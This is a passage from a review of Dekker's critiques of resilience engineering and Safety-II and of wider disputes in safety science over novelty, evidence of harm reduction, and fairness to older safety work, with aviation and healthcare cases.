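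The 2015 review gives an example of where this leads. Collis, Schmid and Tobias had studied the response to Eurostar trains that broke down in the Channel Tunnel. They wrote that management had failed to realize certain things, that both companies had missed signs of a developing incident, and that staff error had led to an early loss of lighting and ventilation. These are the findings of a traditional accident report, expressed in the new vocabulary of resilience. Dekker's own early work is somewhat open to the same problem. He had used the Mann Gulch fire to show that following a rule can be fatal, but a less sympathetic reader could use the same story to criticize the dead firefighters for not adapting.

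**The normative trap** is to assume that local adaptation serves safety. Sea fishing is a counterexample. In *Articulating the Differences Between Safety and Resilience*, Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin (2008) put 34 professional skippers through a simulated fishing campaign in which the skippers had to trade safety against the catch. Once they had left the harbor, the skippers never gave up fishing, even in extreme conditions and whether or not the catch was good. They used many expert strategies to reduce the risk while they carried on, but the safest response would have been to stop.

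Skill of this kind makes each hour in a storm less dangerous, but it also makes skippers willing to spend more hours in storms, so it could increase or decrease overall safety. The skippers may have been bolder in the simulation than they would be at sea, because they were in no physical danger, but the distinction between the danger of each hour and the number of hours holds even if they were. This problem also differs from that of telling adaptation from drift. At Alaska Airlines nobody recognized how much of the safety margin had been lost, whereas a skipper in a storm can see the danger and accepts it.

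In the 2015 review, "normative" had a somewhat different meaning: it described researchers who list the qualities a resilient organization must have and then score organizations against the list. This meaning is closer to what the 2019 book calls the moral trap.

### The return to the individual worker

In the book's postscript, Dekker argues that almost every safety theory begins by trying to improve the system in which people work and ends by asking the people to try harder. He goes through the theories one by one in his Australian Institute of Health and Safety chapter, and the table lists six of them.

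| Approach | Original target | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific management, 1910s | The design of tasks and tools | Workers had to submit completely to tasks that others had designed |
| Heinrich, 1930s | Physical conditions and safeguards | Employers were to tolerate no unsafe act, however small |
| Human factors, 1940s | Technology that did not suit human limits | Some accident reports blame even dead operators for complacency |
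| Swiss cheese model, 1980s and 1990s | Weaknesses in the organization | Workers' unsafe acts became the main hazard again |
| Safety culture, 2000s | The whole organization | Posters and incentive programs try to change workers' attitudes |
| Resilience engineering, 2010s | The capacity of complex systems to adapt | People get the blame for not being resilient enough |

Dekker's partial explanation is that each new idea became a fixed set of tools and a profession that applied them. He does not develop this much, but it is plausible, because a consultant can train a workforce in a week but cannot redesign a refinery that quickly.

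The pattern is real but not completely uniform. Dekker describes ten approaches as starting with the system and nine as returning to the individual. The exception is system safety, the engineering discipline of designing hazards out from the start. For Perrow's theory, the return comes from a rival school, the high reliability researchers, whose recent interest in "mindfulness" implies that somebody should have been paying more attention. Perrow's own theory stayed focused on the structure of the system. So a theory can apparently stay focused on the system, perhaps more easily if it gives managers little to ask of their workers.

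Dekker does not want to take the individual out of safety altogether. He writes that every system leaves people a "discretionary space", in which a pilot decides whether to continue an approach or a surgeon decides whether to switch to open surgery. He hopes that researchers can learn to see "people in systems, rather than people versus systems". This is a reasonable aim, but it does not settle how to respond when a person used that discretion and the result was bad.

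### How far the doubts go

Dekker has not broken with the field. In the same Australian chapter, he calls resilience engineering a "valiant and honest attempt" to say how people can create safety in complex systems, and a careful scholar can avoid the trap he describes.

Researchers can avoid the reductionist trap by studying how people work together, as Bergström and Dekker proposed in 2014. The moral trap is harder to avoid because much of the harm comes later, when a manager or an investigator uses the researchers' ideas. Dekker uses his strongest language here, writing that resilience engineering has been "turned around and used to blame people" and deployed to force individuals to adapt to dangers beyond their control. He names no company or accident in support, and the 2015 review examined papers rather than workplaces. *Dark knights* (Steen, Norman and colleagues, 2024), which Bergström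 co-wrote without Dekker, comes closer to evidence from workplaces with a study of hidden workarounds in commercial aviation. It found that the push for adaptability raises ethical dilemmas and trade-offs, and that leaving these unresolved may hinder safety.

The normative trap is the most damaging to Dekker's own case, because he had argued that managers and inspectors should look for the ability to adapt. If people can use that ability to keep working in conditions they should leave, finding a lot of it does not show that a workplace is safe. The questions for flight crews that he wrote with Lundström in 2006 offer one possible reply. They asked whether a crew would accept a small loss for a larger margin, a test the skippers would have failed. But if resilience is defined to include willingness to stop, the word starts to mean little more than "safety", a problem Bergström and colleagues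 had already noticed.

The same doubts apply to Safety Differently, Dekker's own programme. A manager who looks to workers for solutions and is disappointed can easily blame them. Dekker's list of theories that returned to the individual ends with resilience engineering and does not include Safety Differently. He does, however, pair the programme with a softer response to failure. CANSO's *Keynote Address*, an undated announcement for an air navigation conference, describes him urging providers to strengthen whatever helps everyday work succeed and to respond to failures with "compassion, restoration and learning".

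He also kept publishing in the field, co-writing *Safety II professionals* in 2020. In *Expertise and Resilience*, he was one of the co-authors with Havinga, Bergström and colleagues (2020). They examined how organizations should manage expertise to become more resilient, considering its possible bad effects as well as its good ones, and looked separately at front-line workers, at teams and management, and at the system. This is roughly the approach one would take to avoid the reductionist trap. The rest of the field has been slower to respond. Herrera and colleagues still found in 2025 that many studies concentrate on front-line operators without making clear how those operators benefit, and that resilience engineers rarely criticize their own field.

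Dekker had an obvious opportunity to update his views on June 11, 2026, when Lund University celebrated 20 years of its master's programme in human factors and system safety. The schedule in Woltjer and Bergström (2026), *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, lists an hour-long keynote by him on theoretical and practical developments over that period. Lund University's *Alumni* page confirms that he spoke but does not report what he said, and the proceedings contain no paper by him.

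They do contain a paper by Stéphane De Wolf, a graduate of the programme who takes part in the work of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. De Wolf reports that ideas from resilience engineering have reached the draft of a forthcoming ICAO guide to risk management. He also asks whether rule makers will turn every school of thought into "a compliance checklist".

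## Where critics disagree with Dekker and the field

Dekker's own doubts mostly concern how managers and investigators use resilience engineering. Other critics question whether the field's ideas were new, whether it reduces harm, and whether its researchers treated earlier safety work fairly.

### Is resilience engineering new?

In *Defining Resilience*, a chapter of the 2006 book, Hale and Heijer wrote that the word suggests images such as a boxer dancing out of the corner after a bad round, which for an organization would mean recovering quickly from a disaster. They objected that safety is about preventing accidents, "not just surviving them". They accepted that the term would be useful if it also covered staying within safe limits under difficult conditions. But in a passage that Bergström and colleagues quote, they asked whether there weren't already terms for that, such as high reliability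 organizations or an excellent safety culture. Hollnagel later defined resilience in the wider sense, which answers the objection about prevention but not the question of whether a new term was needed.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued more bluntly, in *Issues in safety science*, that although resilience engineering is presented as new, it is hard to see where it goes beyond the theory of high reliability organizations. He also criticizes that older theory, because he thinks nobody can identify real examples of such organizations with which to test it. If he is right on both counts, resilience engineers adopted an untested theory under a new name.

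The idea may be older still. In the 2026 Lund proceedings edited by Woltjer and Bergström, Hans Nagtegaal points to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that societies become safer through many small trials and errors than through trying to anticipate every danger. Nagtegaal says high reliability researchers adopted this idea of resilience and that it foreshadowed resilience engineering, although Wildavsky was writing about whole societies.

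In *HRO and RE* (2019), Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, including Hale, defend keeping both high reliability research and resilience engineering, arguing that the two schools study different questions. High reliability researchers ask what unusually safe organizations do that others do not, while resilience engineers study everyday work in organizations of all kinds. The schools also differ in their advice. Operators in high reliability organizations often avoid unfamiliar conditions and keep their work predictable by following procedures strictly. Resilience engineers, including Dekker, have recommended more variety in how people work, to match the variety of problems they face.

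One example from Haavik and colleagues makes the difference between high reliability research and resilience engineering look smaller. A pediatric intensive care unit gave its bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions. Mortality fell, but the unit's leaders had to protect the arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways. Haavik and colleagues classify this as high reliability research, but a resilience engineer would probably have recommended the same change.

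Dekker concedes a good deal to Hopkins. In *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) describe resilience engineering as "a kind of action agenda" for high reliability research, and the agenda repeats most of the questions that Dekker wrote for inspectors in 2006. They also credit this older school with discovering that front-line staff hardly define safety as avoiding errors, and instead see it as something they continually create through their work. That view is very close to Dekker's claim that safety is the presence of a capacity.

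On this account, high reliability researchers described safe organizations, while resilience engineers tell people how to create them. Haavik and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider the high reliability school more prescriptive because it lists characteristics for other organizations to copy, while resilience engineers mainly try to understand how people adapt. Defenders of the field's novelty therefore disagree about what is new, which doesn't help their case.

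Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, calls this a "silent debate" in which the two schools rarely cite each other. Resilience engineers have published a great deal but, except in Dekker's 2022 chapter, have offered few factual arguments against the charge that they repeat older work.

The conflicting advice about variety would be the best thing to test. Researchers could compare similar hospital units or control rooms, some that restrict how people may do a job and some that widen the options, to see which handle surprises better. Haavik and colleagues think the two strategies complement each other, which is plausible because a crew can follow checklists strictly on most days and improvise on a bad one. But if the schools never recommend different things in the same situation, Hopkins is right for practical purposes.

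### Does building adaptive capacity reduce harm?

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, which first appeared online in 2020, M. D. Cooper criticizes Safety Differently, Safety-II, and Human and Organizational Performance, a similar movement that came out of the US nuclear industry. Cooper calls them all "New-View". The main charge is that no peer-reviewed study shows that any of them reduces incidents or injuries, even though they have spread to regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Cooper also says that they have no new practical methods, and that involving employees and treating people as the solution were already part of national safety laws.

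Cooper works at BSMS Inc., a safety consultancy, and describes the article as a "position paper". A consultant may have a commercial interest in defending established methods, but this does not affect whether the missing studies exist. The same suspicion applies to the other side. Haavik lists, without endorsing it, the criticism that safety research and business are so closely tied that researchers have an extra reason to advertise their differences.

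In the same article, Cooper argues less convincingly that resilience engineers keep pushing a system toward its limits until something fails, and then have to add the controls they complain about. This argument relies on another writer's description of the field as operating "as close as possible to the boundaries of failure". It does not fit Dekker's version, because his 2004 definition was about steering back from those boundaries.

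The 2025 review by Herrera and colleagues does not mention Cooper, but it is the best available account of what the field had produced after 20 years. The field had developed methods. The Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions, adapted to each industry, about how well an organization anticipates, monitors, responds and learns. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps the functions that make up a piece of work and how variations in them can combine. Researchers have used it in healthcare, transport, and oil and gas. Having these methods does not prove that the approach works, and Hollnagel himself said he based the grid's four abilities on pragmatic reasoning, not data.

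American Airlines collects observations of what goes well on ordinary flights and has "Learning Improvement Teams" to help it learn from them. In healthcare, researchers and clinicians have met every year since about 2013. In studies in Norway and Sweden, staff liked the learning tools that came out of this work and used them to discuss how things go well. The ideas also appear in documents from the World Health Organization and several health ministries. Shipping has made much less progress. Most of the maritime work is still conceptual, and Herrera and colleagues call it "an exercise for a limited group of researchers".

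None of these results shows how many accidents were avoided or patients spared. Hospital staff can enjoy a discussion that does not make their patients safer. Herrera and colleagues, who work in the field, say that healthcare still needs validated frameworks and that the field needs more solid evidence that its advice to managers improves work-as-done. They also complain that most studies analyze resilience after the event. This is awkward because the field was founded on a dislike of hindsight. They think the field depends too much on a few prominent people, and they describe Dekker as the "political" one among them. Their review was not systematic, so it could have missed outcome studies, but they had good reason to mention any they knew of.

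In the 2026 Lund proceedings, Couteaux and Smoker looked for empirical work on Safety-II in particular. They counted 12 journal articles with the term in the title or abstract in 2012 and 100 in 2025. Their search for papers with empirical findings returned only seven, five of them from conferences. That search was probably narrow, given how much healthcare research Herrera and colleagues describe.

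The strongest of the seven is Bram Couteaux's own study of airline landings. An approach is "unstabilized" if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up as it nears the runway. Couteaux used a sample of 5,000 flights to study how crews achieved stabilized approaches, whereas the usual method is to study the ones that go wrong. Couteaux also checked the findings in a simulator and helped turn them into changes to procedures and training. After a year, unstabilized approaches had fallen by 37 percent.

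This is the kind of measurable improvement Cooper could not find, but it comes from a short conference paper. Couteaux and Smoker mention no comparison with pilots who kept the old procedures, so something else that changed that year may explain part of the drop. The study also measures success by counting failures. Haavik and colleagues had predicted this difficulty in 2019, arguing that it is hard to recognize what goes right without some idea of what could go wrong. The result supports studying normal work, but it is not a reason to stop counting what goes wrong.

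Couteaux and Smoker think Safety-II helps organizations learn things that workers know and rarely get to pass on, but they do not think it is a validated theory of safety. Their conclusion seems right, and it is much more modest than Dekker's argument that safety should be judged by the ability to adapt.

A proper trial would introduce the approach at randomly chosen sites first and at the others later. Choosing what to measure is harder. Cooper wants evidence of fewer incidents and injuries, but Dekker argues that companies suppress those numbers. Flight data avoid this problem because the aircraft records them automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report.

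Dekker has made a concession that complicates such a trial. He and his colleagues accept that older methods based on rules, consistent performance and incident reports can still bring significant gains in moderately safe activities, such as driving, charter flights and the chemical industry. They think these methods are reaching their limits in airline aviation, where accidents are already extremely rare. His approach is therefore easiest to test in activities where he thinks the older methods still work. It is hardest to test in fields like airline aviation, where he thinks people need it most. The chemical company that he and his colleagues audited in 2007 is in the moderately safe group.

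### Is the picture of older safety work fair?

Both disputes assume there was an older approach to compare with. Nancy Leveson, who co-edited the 2006 book, thinks the field largely invented that approach. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has almost nothing in common with what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She bases this on 40 years of her own work, mainly in aerospace and defense, and on her reading of engineering history.

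Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man. For example, Hollnagel writes that the usual practice of accident analysis and risk assessment implies a belief that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". If designers had foreseen and prevented everything, the risk would be zero and there would be nothing to assess. She is also frustrated that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing practices and then recommends that people keep using them alongside Safety-II.

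Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, is mostly a new label for System Safety, which engineers have used in American aerospace and defense since the 1950s. These engineers try to build safety into the whole system, including its software and management. Leveson considers Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it concentrates almost entirely on human operators. She thinks it resembles practices in industries that have many accidents and usually blame the operators.

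Leveson based her criticisms only on Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II, and several of these criticisms do not apply to Dekker. He agrees with her that safety depends on the whole system, and he drew on her work in his accounts of the Alaska Airlines and Helios crashes. With the first of his three traps, he also warns against looking only at operators. And he gives older methods more credit than Leveson says Hollnagel does. For example, Dekker and colleagues write that safety management systems, the formal programs that regulators now require of airlines, may have made aviation safer.

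But Leveson's point that workplace safety, or preventing injuries on the job, is almost completely different from the safety of an engineered system such as an aircraft does apply. Dekker and Pitzer relied on a similar distinction when they showed that low injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Safety Differently blurs the distinction again by taking a view of expertise that Dekker developed largely from airline accidents and applying it to workplace safety, as in the case of a wildlife surveyor wearing an unnecessary hard hat. Dekker may be right about both kinds of safety, but evidence about one only weakly supports claims about the other.

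Some historical evidence also suggests that Dekker's side has been unfair to its predecessors. In another of the 2026 Lund papers, Carsten Busch traces the accident triangle, H. W. Heinrich's idea that many minor events lie beneath each serious injury. Busch writes that "new view" authors, including Dekker, have criticized the triangle partly to position themselves. Yet in the 1920s Heinrich complained that safety management depended too much on outcomes, which were largely random, and he wanted managers to act before anybody got hurt. Dekker and Pitzer made a related complaint about injury counts more than 80 years later.

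Busch mainly asks whether the "new view" has an evolutionary disadvantage. He treats ideas as memes, which spread when people find them easy to remember and copy. "Drift" competes with "root cause", and "adaptation" with "human error", and the older ideas are simpler and already built into management systems. Human and Organizational Performance has spread more successfully, which Busch attributes partly to its five principles and catchy images. But he warns that ideas lose substance as they spread, citing the use of resilience to make workers responsible.

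This is plausible, but Busch does not test it against another explanation, that managers have seen little evidence that the new view works. His argument also applies to the new view. The contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II is easy to remember and repeat, which may help explain why it persists despite objections like Leveson's.

Haavik points out that almost nobody outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I, so the debate has only one real party. Leveson came forward as an opponent, but she rejected the label too. Couteaux and Smoker reply that a theory can be incomplete and still produce useful knowledge. They also cite studies of Beijing taxis and merchant shipping in which organizational factors became more prominent once researchers asked how resilience is created. These studies are some evidence against the charge that Safety-II looks only at operators, but they do not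 support Hollnagel's description of engineers.

Historians could settle much of this by sampling accident reports, engineering standards and company safety plans from before 2004, and checking how often they addressed no causes beyond a broken part or a careless worker. The answer would probably vary by industry. Companies that paid bonuses for low injury rates fit Hollnagel's account fairly well, but the aerospace programs that Leveson describes do not.

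Neither side's account fully fits a recent problem with Airbus aircraft, which Couteaux, Smoker, Woods and four others describe in *The limits of Safety circa 2025*. In July 2025 the French accident investigation bureau reported on three incidents in which a unit that manages the radios failed on A320neo and A321neo aircraft. The failure could disable the radio, the collision-avoidance system and the transponder, which tells controllers where the aircraft is. Twice, aircraft came too close together while the crews did not know about the conflicting traffic. The bureau knew of at least ten more events that nobody had investigated.

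A certified fix had existed since December 2024, but the whole fleet was not due to have it until the end of 2026. The aircraft kept flying, although the bureau thought another incident was likely before then. The European regulator advised air traffic control organizations to prepare, but two months later some of them reportedly had not heard of the advice. During the incidents, controllers turned to military radar and, in one case, to the public tracking service Flightradar24, which proved inaccurate. Couteaux, Woods and the others ask whether the authorities were relying on people to adapt, but only in a "half-hearted" way.

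In 2022, Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods wrote that failure in aviation today is "not really" the result of broken components. In this case the trouble began with a broken component, and the remedy included a software upgrade, the kind of engineering Leveson defends. But until every aircraft had the upgrade, safety depended partly on how well pilots and controllers could improvise, and the regulator's advice had not reached everyone who needed it. Woods and his co-authors have reconstructed two of the three events and plan to interview the pilots and controllers involved.
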